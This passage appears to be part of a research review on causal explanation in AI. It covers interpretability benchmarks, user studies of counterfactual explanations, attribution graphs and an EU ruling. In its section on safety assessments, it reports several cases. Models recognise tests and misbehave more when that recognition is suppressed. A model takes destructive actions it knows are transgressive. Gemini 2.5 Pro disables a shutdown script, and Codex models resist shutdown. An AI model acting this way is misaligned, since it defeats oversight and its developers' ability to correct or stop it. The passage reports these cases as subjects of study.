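| Method | Distance on GPT-2, name task (0 is best) | True connection ranked higher, known circuit |
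|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| EAP, with average values as replacements | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Patching every connection one at a time gave the best imitation of GPT-2, but it did worse than a random ranking at finding the known circuit in an artificial network. Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may explain part of the failure. They also point out that the effects of patching connections individually may not predict the effect of patching many together. A result from one artificial network is not much evidence, but it is a good reason not to treat faithfulness as a measure of whether an explanation is correct.

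The benchmark's other track tests how well methods find variables, such as the position of the right answer in a list of choices. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that have the predicted result. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best. For the position of the right answer in Llama, its IIA averaged 77% across layers, compared with 66% for a selection of single neurons and 58% for a selection of sparse autoencoder features. DAS had the advantage of learning its directions from the target variable. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is fairer, because Mueller and colleagues selected both in the same way. The features were generally no better than neurons.

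All the methods did poorly on the carry in two-digit addition. DAS averaged 54% in Llama and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. Mueller and colleagues described the Gemma results as no better than chance and wrote that beating these scores would require real progress. But swaps can also succeed through a spurious link, as Sutter and colleagues showed with the parasite features they found in two-digit addition.

Later entries have improved several scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that attracted three teams for circuits and one for variables. Combining the rankings of several methods raised the performance ratio for GPT-2 on the name task to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign from sample to sample, which gave some of the lowest distances but a much worse one than existing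 methods for Llama on the questions about colours. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a method that achieved a smaller distance than any of the benchmark's original methods on three of five Llama tasks. The method in *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) only matched EAP and EAP-IG.

The one team that looked for variables added a non-linear step to DAS. The average IIA in Llama rose from 58% to 70% for the country a city belongs to and stayed about the same for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that the gain may come from the map's flexibility. The benchmark does not penalize flexibility, so a team can rank higher by making its map more flexible.

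### Systems with an agreed description

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested the scores themselves. They simulated ten systems for which scientists or engineers agree on a simpler description. For example, the gas laws describe a gas made of many particles, and an instruction set describes a processor made of transistors. The other systems include predators and prey, a gene network, and a small transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, they specified how the detailed variables correspond to the simpler ones. They then made false versions by changing the system, the description or the correspondence between them.

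A good score should be close to zero for the true descriptions and clearly higher for the false ones. Méloux and colleagues tested more than thirty scores. Some compare only the outputs of the system and the description, some compare how those outputs change when the inputs change, and others measure what information the system's internal states contain. Many scores could not be calculated for every system, and several assigned large errors to true descriptions. Scores based on causal abstraction, which compare the effects of matching interventions, were the most accurate and worked on all the systems.

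Six smaller experiments compared the causal scores. In each, a true and a false explanation either looked identical in normal operation or differed only under particular interventions. IIA detected the false explanation in two of the six. A new score, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), detected it in all six, but in only four when Méloux and colleagues switched off its test of omitted variables.

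CAE = average of D(explanation after do(ν), τ(system after do(μ)))

In this formula, μ is an intervention on the detailed system and ν is the matching intervention on the explanation. The map τ translates the system's state into the explanation's terms, and D measures how far apart the two results are. The average is over many randomly chosen interventions, which can set several variables at once. Some also overwrite variables that the explanation leaves out. The explanation implies that these variables have no influence, so any resulting change in the output adds to the error.

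In the loan example, suppose someone explains the bank's program as score = income + 2 × savings, but the program also subtracts 50 if a fraud flag is set to 1. The flag is 0 for every applicant in the test data. Swapping incomes or savings between these applicants always changes the score as predicted, so the explanation gets a perfect IIA. If we also set the flag to 0 or 1 at random in half of the tests, the explanation is wrong by 50 points in a quarter of all tests, which gives a CAE of 12.5.

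IIA also compares only final outputs. If the explanation includes a risk grade that the program stores in the bank's records but does not use in the decision, the explanation can be completely wrong about the grade without lowering its IIA. An explanation with perfect IIA can therefore still be wrong about the intermediate steps or about everything else being irrelevant.

The evidence for testing omitted variables is limited. Méloux and colleagues note that only the logic circuit and the gene network have any omitted variables, so there was nothing extra to test in the other systems. The test helped most clearly in two of the six small experiments, one of which involved a hidden common cause. But it is justified even without many examples, because researchers cannot know that a variable has no effect if they never change it.

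Overwriting omitted variables can also make a true explanation look worse. In one of the small experiments, overwriting sometimes pushed the system into states it never reaches on its own, and the error of the true explanation rose. The dispute over interventional Shapley values was about the same problem. If the bank has abolished the fraud flag and no program can set it, an explanation that ignores the flag is good enough for most purposes.

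### Error bounds on a score

Each of these scores averages a limited number of tests. In most of the systems that Méloux and colleagues simulated, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a false explanation from a true one, but rare errors take more interventions to find. They compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a list, and paired them with an explanation that was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. Detecting this error reliably took about 2.5 interventions per number in the list. For lists of 15 numbers, the error occurs in one list out of 15, and detecting it took nearly 40 interventions.

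Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to put error bounds on such scores. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the claim is about. If the score for each test lies between 0 and 1 and the number of tests n is fixed in advance, then with probability 1 − δ

|measured average − true average| ≤ √[ln(2/δ) / 2n]

With 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, the measured average is within 0.030 of the true one. This guarantee fails if researchers check the result repeatedly and stop when they like it, as they often do. A confidence sequence gives a bound after each test, and all the bounds hold simultaneously, so the guarantee remains valid whenever researchers stop. The simplest version spreads the permitted 5% chance of error over all possible stopping points, which widens the bound after 2,000 tests to 0.070.

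In a tighter version, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the true average. If a value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. Researchers can therefore reject a value once the gambler has reached that multiple by betting against it. The gambler wins quickly when the test results vary little, and in Asiaee's experiments this version needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests.

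Asiaee applied both versions to circuits for the name task in GPT-2. Restoring 13 heads in a damaged run brought back 97.2% of the normal preference for the right name on average. With the betting method, 357 tests were enough to establish that the true figure was at least 95%, while 2,000 were not enough with the simpler method. Restoring three heads alone brought back 96.4%, so the larger circuit adds little by this measure, even though the original study of the circuit found many more heads involved.

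Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, provided that they weight the results to correct for it. If they run one kind of test twice as often as planned, each of its results counts half as much. They need a further correction if they try many components and report the best one. If they try all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the standard correction divides δ by 144, which widens the fixed bound for 2,000 tests from 0.030 to 0.047.

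The bounds hold only for the interventions the researcher chose. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a version that kept only half of the units in one layer. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time. At a 50% chance, they agreed 68.9% of the time. A claim that the smaller network is "99% faithful" therefore means little without the swap rate.

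The bounds also do not show that an explanation is true. Asiaee distinguishes estimation, which the method improves, from identification, which it does not address. With enough tests, a researcher could certify a high success rate even for the spurious map that makes a swapped carry change Llama's sums by 7.

### From constructed cases to large models

A score's failures on constructed cases generalize to large models better than its successes do. If a score cannot detect a false explanation of a system with a handful of variables, researchers have no reason to rely on it for a network with billions. But a score that passes on a small system may still fail on a large one, because researchers were given the correct map between the small system's details and the explanation. For a language model, they have to search for that map, and parasite features arise during that search. Méloux and colleagues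 acknowledge that CAE does not rule out maps that someone has made complicated enough to pass.

The number of tests needed should be less of an obstacle. In the experiment with compiled transformers, it depended on how often the explanation was wrong, not on the size of the network. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects one prompt in a hundred, researchers would need about 300 random tests. For an error that affects one prompt in a million, they would need about three million, unless they knew which kinds of prompts to test.

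Rankings of methods carry over less well between tests. Rewriting by a language model ranked best on CEBaB but nearly last on the newer datasets, and patching every connection worked extremely well on GPT-2 but very poorly on the network with a known circuit. Researchers choosing a method for a new model should therefore test the method on a constructed case that resembles the intended use, including in the kind of intervention.

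Few explanations of language models' internals are known to be correct. The largest model in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has 8 billion parameters, and nobody knows its true circuits. Networks with known circuits do relatively simple tasks because people have to design the circuits by hand, and ordinary training may not produce circuits as tidy as these. Existing benchmarks also mainly test whether a method finds the right parts of a network. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for explaining what each part does once it has been found. The benchmark is built on InterpBench, a collection of networks with known circuits.

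## Experiments on whether causal explanations help people

A correct explanation is useful only if people can understand it and act on it. Miller's review gave reasons to expect that causal and contrastive explanations would suit people well, and researchers have since tested this in experiments. They usually measure understanding by asking people to predict what an AI system will do, and satisfaction or trust by asking for ratings. The ratings often don't match how well people predict the system's behavior.

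### "Because" and "if"

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to use a simulated app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. The app applies a standard formula to five features: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the person's stomach is full or empty. Participants judged 40 cases and saw the app's decision after each one. One group also read a counterfactual explanation, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group read a causal explanation, such as that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

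| Measure | Counterfactual | Causal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both parts | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (8 to 40) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

Accuracy differed reliably only between the counterfactual and control groups, by about two correct answers in 40. Warren and colleagues report an effect size of 0.22 standard deviations, although their means and standard deviations imply about 0.6. Ratings differed much more, with the counterfactual group scoring 0.76 standard deviations above the causal group for satisfaction and 0.88 for trust. The causal group also gave lower ratings than the control group, but that difference was not reliable.

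The type of feature mattered more for accuracy than the type of explanation. In the second part, people scored 0.96 standard deviations higher when they considered gender than when they considered weight. They also improved with practice on gender and stomach fullness but not on the three numerical features. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of different values each feature had may explain this, since the cases included 60 drinking times but only two genders.

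The word "causal" is misleading here. Warren and colleagues produced both kinds of explanation by changing one feature of a case until the app's decision flipped, then described the result with "if" for one group and "because" for the other. Both sentences report the same intervention on the app's input, so both are causal explanations in the sense that Pearl's followers care about, and neither required a causal model of drinking. Readers of the "if" sentence also learn that John's limit lies between 3 and 4 units, while readers of the "because" sentence learn only that 4 is too many. The experiment therefore compares two wordings, one more informative than the other, and provides little evidence about whether causal methods produce better explanations.

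Other studies use "causal" in the same way. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) asked people to choose a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation or no explanation in six scenes from smart homes and offices. In scenes where nobody could have changed the relevant conditions, the two explanations differed only in their wording. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025), by contrast, classes counterfactuals in causal inference as causal and those in XAI as correlational. Most models do learn correlations from their data, but the effect of changing an input on a model's output is causal.

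### How people reason from causes and counterfactuals

One psychological explanation for why people like counterfactuals is that thinking about both what happened and what could have happened gives them more information to reason with, though it takes more effort. Warren and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which people who heard a causal statement looked at a single picture, while those who heard a counterfactual looked at several. When people reflect on an imagined bad event, they come up with about twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual ones.

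People also combine an explanation with what they already know. If they hear that lightning causes forest fires and that there was lightning, most infer that there was a fire. Far fewer do so after a reminder that the leaves on the forest floor have to be dry. People are also less willing to infer rain from a wet lawn if they know that a sprinkler could have wetted it. A driver who hears that six units of alcohol put someone over the limit may therefore doubt the explanation after remembering that a full stomach makes a difference. Beckers's definition of a sufficient explanation could help, since it requires the explainer to state what else has to hold.

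Ratings of understanding are also unreliable because people tend to overestimate how well they understand things. They think they know how a zip or a helicopter works, then lower their rating after trying to explain it step by step. An explanation of an AI system can create the same false confidence.

Later experiments compared counterfactual ("if") and causal ("because") explanations in a familiar domain, the drink-driving app, and an unfamiliar one, a chemical safety app. The chemical app used the same cases under new labels, such as pH instead of units of alcohol. In the first experiment, 177 people rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the apps' decisions equally well with both. Familiarity affected accuracy more than the type of explanation did. People were right 66% of the time for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing.

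Counterfactuals did improve accuracy slightly when another 173 people had to decide for themselves whether to drive or to handle a chemical. They worked better than "because" sentences for cases the app classified as safe, but worse for unsafe ones. In both kinds of case, the more useful sentence mentioned the bad outcome, so the mention of danger may have mattered more than the grammar.

Two more experiments, with 370 people in total, reversed all the apps' decisions and explanations. People then agreed with the drink-driving app 42% to 43% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the chemical app, and the wording made no difference to accuracy. They evidently relied on their own knowledge of alcohol and ignored explanations that contradicted it, which they could not do for the chemicals.

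### When satisfaction and understanding come apart

An explanation that people like but learn little from may lead them to trust a system too much. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier test of a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. Compared with a control group, people who received contrastive rules felt they understood the app better, but they predicted its advice no more accurately and tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

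Wang and Yin found that counterfactuals helped people predict a model's decisions but did not reliably increase their confidence or trust in it, according to *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025). Researchers therefore cannot use people's ability to predict a model's decisions as a measure of their trust in it, or the reverse.

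In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) studied alterfactual explanations and found a difference in participants' understanding but not in their satisfaction. Alterfactuals make the largest possible changes to features that don't affect a decision. For a loan, an alterfactual might show applicants that the decision would be the same whatever their gender. These explanations fill the gap that Wachter and colleagues warned about, since an ordinary counterfactual cannot show that a feature was irrelevant.

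The experiment used a neural network that distinguishes ankle boots from sneakers. It divided 131 people into four groups, who saw counterfactual images, alterfactual images, both or neither. Participants predicted the network's answer for eight pictures, half of which it had misclassified. Their accuracy compared as follows:

| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Alterfactual over no explanation | 0.79 |
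| Alterfactual over counterfactual | 0.51 |
| Both over no explanation | 0.97 |
| Both over counterfactual | 0.69 |

Counterfactuals alone were not reliably better than no explanation. Average satisfaction was between 3.5 and 3.7 on a five-point scale in all three groups that received explanations, and the groups were equally good at naming the features the network used.

The task may partly explain the size of the alterfactual effect. An alterfactual image always belongs to the class the network chose, and Mertes and colleagues used only pictures for which this had worked. If the altered picture looked like a boot, a participant could answer "boot" without understanding anything about the network. A test on new pictures without explanations, like the second part of the drink-driving experiment, would rule this out.

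Two recent studies give counterfactuals less support. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people made loan decisions with help from an AI system. Those given counterfactuals reported understanding the AI's information less well than those given no explanation, and they understood their explanations less well than those given feature-based ones. One participant found the explanation helpful but hard to trust without knowing the mechanism behind it. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) used a task about house prices to compare no explanation, feature importance scores, and two forms of counterfactual, one naming a single alternative value and the other a range. It did not confirm the benefits that earlier work had found for single-value counterfactuals.

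Domnich and colleagues studied what makes people satisfied with a counterfactual explanation. They had 206 people each rate 30 explanations for satisfaction and seven other qualities, and kept the data from 196 of them. The best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility (whether a person could make the suggested change) and trust (the belief that the change would bring about the desired result). Without these two, the other five qualities still explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction. More complex explanations were not necessarily less satisfying.

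Feasibility and trust both concern what would happen if someone followed the advice, which depends on how the world works. This gives some support to researchers who want recourse to use a causal model. But the participants rated only whether they believed a change would work, and they could not check. A confidently worded explanation based on a wrong causal graph could have scored just as well. The same people gave all the ratings, so a general liking for an explanation could have raised every score.

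### Reading an explanation of the model as a fact about the world

People may act on a counterfactual even when it describes only the model. Tešić and Hahn (2022) showed this in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, using a fictional friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. An AI system predicts that Tom earns less than £30,000. One group of participants also read counterfactuals about nine features, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Another group saw only the prediction, and a control group was told nothing about AI.

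Participants then rated from 0 to 100 whether people with each feature tend to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to increase his salary. In the first experiment, with 93 people, those who read the counterfactuals recommended the actions more strongly than either of the other groups did. However, they were no more likely to see the features as signs of a high salary than people who saw only the prediction. The explanations had therefore changed their beliefs about causes but not about correlations. The effect was small and did not appear for education or type of employer, probably because participants already believed that those affect salary.

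A second experiment with 271 people confirmed the result and tested a remedy. Some participants read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what causes higher salaries. With the note, recommendations fell to about the level of the groups that saw a prediction but no explanation.

This is a problem for the defence that counterfactual explanations only describe the model, because readers also draw conclusions about the world from them. A warning is much easier to provide than a causal model of salaries, and it seems to prevent some of the misunderstanding, but it doesn't tell Tom how to earn more. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) found that feature-based explanations can also change how people understand the world. They ran one experiment with an investment game and another in which property experts priced real German flats.

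### Explanations computed from a causal model

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues came closer to testing the method itself. They trained an AI agent to play a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and fight. They drew the causal graph by hand, with nine variables such as the number of supply depots and the number of enemy units destroyed. A program learned the equations relating these variables while the agent trained. In a test without human participants, the model predicted the agent's next action about 95% of the time.

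The program answers questions by comparing the consequences of two actions in the causal model. If someone asks why the agent did not build barracks, the program replies that the agent needs more supply depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings. In the experiment, 120 people in four equal groups watched clips of the game. Three of the groups also received explanations. All participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

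| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| From the causal model | 10.9 |
| From a more detailed causal model | 10.2 |
| Naming variables that the action is likely to affect | 9.0 |
| None | 8.5 |

Always answering "I don't know" would score 8, so people without explanations had learned very little. The simpler causal explanations raised the average score by 2.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 4.3). The more detailed ones did not reliably improve scores compared with no explanation. People rated the simpler causal explanations higher for completeness, satisfaction and detail than explanations that only named variables. Although they predicted better, they did not report significantly better understanding, and trust did not differ reliably.

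This experiment is the best evidence here that explanations derived from a structural causal model (SCM) can improve understanding. The SCM describes the game, not the network that chooses the agent's actions, so the result also suggests that a model of the world can help people predict a system that pursues goals in it. But the causal explanations included the agent's goal, while the rival explanations included only a likely effect of the action. Knowing the goal may have been enough to improve understanding. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no group that learned the goal without the causal reasoning.

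Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers*, also generated explanations from causal graphs and SCMs, but they varied only the presentation. Half of their 240 participants read a direct description of each model, and the other half read a story with the same facts. The models covered private tutoring and central bank interest rates. Average accuracy on six questions about causes was 87.9% with the direct text and 91.5% with the story. This difference was not reliable in the planned main analysis, but it was in a secondary analysis.

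The story seemed to help most with questions about total effects. For example, if tutoring affects test scores partly by reducing sleep, an analyst who holds sleep constant will miss part of tutoring's effect. In the secondary analysis, the story's advantage on these questions was 9 percentage points, but the main model did not confirm this after correction for multiple comparisons. More than three quarters of participants answered all six questions correctly, which left little room for either text to improve scores.

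Deng and colleagues then watched 24 other people use the graphs, the direct text and the stories freely. All of them used the graph or its numbers to work out the structure, and 20 used the direct text to check details such as whether an effect was positive or negative. Stories helped with unfamiliar subjects, although seven people complained of distracting detail. Seventeen had trouble with competing pathways or wanted to control other variables. One participant asked to see how changing one factor would affect another if everything else stayed the same, which is a request for an intervention. These observations are useful for designing causal explanations, but every participant received causal information, so the study cannot show whether such information is better than the alternatives.

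### What a decisive experiment would compare

A better test would keep the wording the same and change only how researchers compute the content. In the loan example, everyone would read about the refused applicant, who has an income of 40 and savings of 10, and would see the sentence "With an income of __, you would have been approved," with the number filled in by different methods for different participants.

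| How researchers compute the number | Income in the sentence |
|---|---|
| Changing only the income entry in the program | 60 |
| Using the correct causal model, in which savings rise by 0.5 for each extra 1 of income | 50 |
| Using a wrong causal model, in which savings rise by 1 | 47 |

Participants would then answer two questions. Would the program approve a form with an income of 50 and savings of 10? Would this applicant get the loan after a pay rise to 50? The correct answers are no and yes. People who read "60" should do better on the first question, and people who read "50" should do better on the second. Those who read "47" might be just as satisfied, but an applicant who followed that advice would score 74 and be refused again. The experimenters could also tell half of each group whether their number describes a change to the form or a change in the applicant's life, to test whether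 a clear label prevents the confusion that Tešić and Hahn found.

Other groups would receive no explanation or a feature attribution of similar length. Researchers would score everyone's predictions and choices against a simulated world with known equations, and separately collect ratings of satisfaction, trust and confidence. The questions would have to be harder than those of Deng and colleagues, and the groups much larger than those of Warren and colleagues. In the latter study, the counterfactual and causal groups differed in accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, a study needs about 230 people per group, more than five times as many as Warren and colleagues had.

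## Causal explanation in AI laboratories and in law

AI companies now intervene on the internals of models before releasing them, and European law requires companies to explain some automated decisions to the people affected. These cases show how people use causal explanations outside controlled studies, but they do not establish that the methods work in general, because companies choose which results to publish and nobody has a correct explanation to compare those results with.

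### Attribution graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the company Anthropic, responds to individual prompts. They used attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain in detail. The method has five steps:

1. Train a substitute for the model's MLPs, whose neurons usually take part in many unrelated computations. The substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, has features that are easier to interpret, and only a few are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku has 30 million features.
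2. Fit the substitute to one prompt. Researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model's run and add error terms for whatever the features miss, so that the output matches exactly.
3. Draw an arrow from each active feature to the later features it influences.
4. Remove the features that matter least, and group related ones by hand. The default setting removes about 90% of the graph's nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
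5. Suppress or activate features in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

The strength of an arrow from feature s to feature t is

influence = activity of s × weight from s to t

and the total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming arrows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a "say Austin" feature, so its arrow has a strength of 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes another 3, the total is 5. The graph then predicts that removing the Texas feature would leave 3.

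In one experiment, Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, although the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside it.

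The graphs also suggest why researchers have struggled to find a carry in two-digit addition. For sums such as 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku that work like entries in an addition table, so that a 6 and a 9 in the ones place directly favour answers ending in 5. Other features favour answers of roughly the right size. Haiku seems to combine several such rules of thumb. If Llama adds in a similar way, it may have no separate carry to find.

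Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure reflects their own judgement of how useful the graphs were, not how accurate. Their published examples come from these successes, and even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they can show that information moved from one word to another but not why.

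The substitute is an imperfect copy. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the largest substitute without error terms predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, in a test that excluded the easiest predictions. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match by construction, so the match is not evidence that the mechanisms are the same. Disabling features in the original model gives better evidence. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect measured by disabling the first feature. But when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the substitute and the original, the results were similar one layer later and diverged considerably over further layers.

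Letting a feature write to many layers can also hide intermediate steps. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a substitute with separate features for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to a single layer. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* tested for this problem in a small logical network with a known mechanism. The transcoder could replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of single steps that gave the same outputs, and the training penalty that limits how many features are active encouraged this. Because the error removes steps, it is a reason to distrust a graph that shows no intermediate step, but a much weaker reason to doubt the Texas step.

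Researchers at Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have since worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

### Interventions in safety assessments

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and the results of safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the company's first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Anthropic used them because Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests but had also become much better at recognising tests, so it might not behave as well outside them.

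*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how the researchers steered the model to suppress this recognition. They used features from sparse autoencoders, and directions found by comparing prompts that described a scenario as real with prompts that described it as fiction. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. The steering was part of an audit before release, so it affected what the researchers could conclude from the tests but did not change the released model.

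Anthropic repeated this kind of intervention on Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, a critical newsletter article, reports that suppressing the model's representations of being tested increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with human misuse and harmful instructions from developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also lists attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features among the practical tools used in the alignment assessment. The company concluded that none of the increases it had observed was serious enough to affect its decision to release the model, and it released Opus 4.6 under its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. Interpretability informed the assessment of the model's behaviour, but tests of dangerous capabilities and expert judgement largely determined the safeguards.

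Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, followed in April. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of its methods, describes an experiment with directions that represent emotions. Researchers found these directions by comparing the model's activations on stories about characters with different feelings. Steering the model towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering it towards negative ones made them less common. A monitoring system that treated only negative emotions as a warning sign could therefore miss some of the danger. The experiment establishes that steering affects behaviour, but not that the model has feelings or that each direction represents only an emotion.

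Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while carrying them out. This affects the choice of fix, because teaching a model which actions are forbidden will not help much if it already represents them as forbidden. But finding such a representation in the activations shows only that it is associated with the action. To learn whether it restrains or encourages the action, researchers would have to change the representation and observe what the model does.

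Interventions can also change what a model learns. In a project that Nanda and colleagues supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang tried to stop a model from learning an unwanted pattern that appeared in every training example. They removed the directions for the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. The method helped prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. This is a clearer example of a fix than the steering experiments because the intervention produced a different trained model.

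Some problems can be solved without access to a model's internals. Nanda and colleagues studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This intervention on the input tested the explanation and solved the problem in that setting. However, the research organisation Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the same instruction.

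### Judging interpretability by results

Nanda and colleagues conclude from such cases that an incomplete understanding of a model is good enough if it lets researchers succeed at a task that tracks their goal. Their team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, but made less progress than they wanted. They now start from a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping future models from behaving differently under test, and choose a proxy task they can measure on today's models. They try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only if these fail.

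The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is the best argument for this approach. The team spent much of 2024 on them, often measuring progress by how accurately a few active features could reconstruct a model's activations. Nobody knew how accurate the reconstruction had to be for the features to be useful. The team learned more by testing a specific prediction, that classifiers built from these features would work better on new kinds of data. The prediction was mostly false, and the team lowered the method's priority. It still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for.

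Joshi and colleagues reply that we can generalize from success on a proxy task only if the evidence rules out rival explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal, which is a requirement of identifiability. They disagree with Nanda and colleagues about the failed classifiers. In their view, the failure was predictable because the training data did not determine which features should carry over to new data. They accept that exploratory work may not need such guarantees, but argue that people need to know why a method works and when it will stop working before they rely on it where mistakes are dangerous.

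In the Sonnet 4.5 case, for example, Nanda and colleagues themselves mention a rival explanation. The direction for recognising tests might also contain concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it could cause bad behaviour that the model would never show in ordinary use. They doubt this happened but think it is important to check. They also report that several other steering directions completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it attempt blackmail. Suppressing those mentions therefore does not determine how the model will behave.

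The two explanations agree about the original tests but predict different results elsewhere:

| Explanation | Steering in an obvious test | Steering when nothing suggests a test |
|---|---|---|
| The direction affects only the recognition of tests | More misbehaviour | Little change |
| The direction also affects misalignment | More misbehaviour | More misbehaviour |

An experiment in the second setting could separate them, although such settings are hard to create. Nanda and colleagues note that the model can detect text written by a language model, which rules out most of the easy ways to make realistic tests. Records of real use might work better.

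Joshi and colleagues are right about cases like this one, where researchers want to infer what a model will do in situations they cannot observe. Their requirement matters less when researchers can directly measure the result they care about. Someone who only wants Gemini 2.5 Pro to allow shutdown in one program can add the instruction and test that program many times. The occasional failures of the Codex models matter only if someone wants to use the same instruction elsewhere.

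The two positions are also closer in practice than they first appear. Nanda and colleagues tell researchers to keep asking how a proxy could diverge from the goal, and give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". Looking for such failures is a way to rule out rival explanations. Researchers cannot yet identify all of a large model's variables, so the most useful compromise is to test the rival explanations that would change the decision. For Sonnet 4.5, that means finding out whether steering revealed misbehaviour or caused it, which does not require a full account of how the model recognises tests.

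### The right to an explanation in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court asked the Court of Justice how much more the company had to explain.

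The Court ruled that people can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let them understand which of their data the company used. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. In CK's case, the company also had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the score it sent her. The main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it.

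The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. The Court permitted such an explanation in a case like this one, but it did not require every company to provide one or say that one is always enough.

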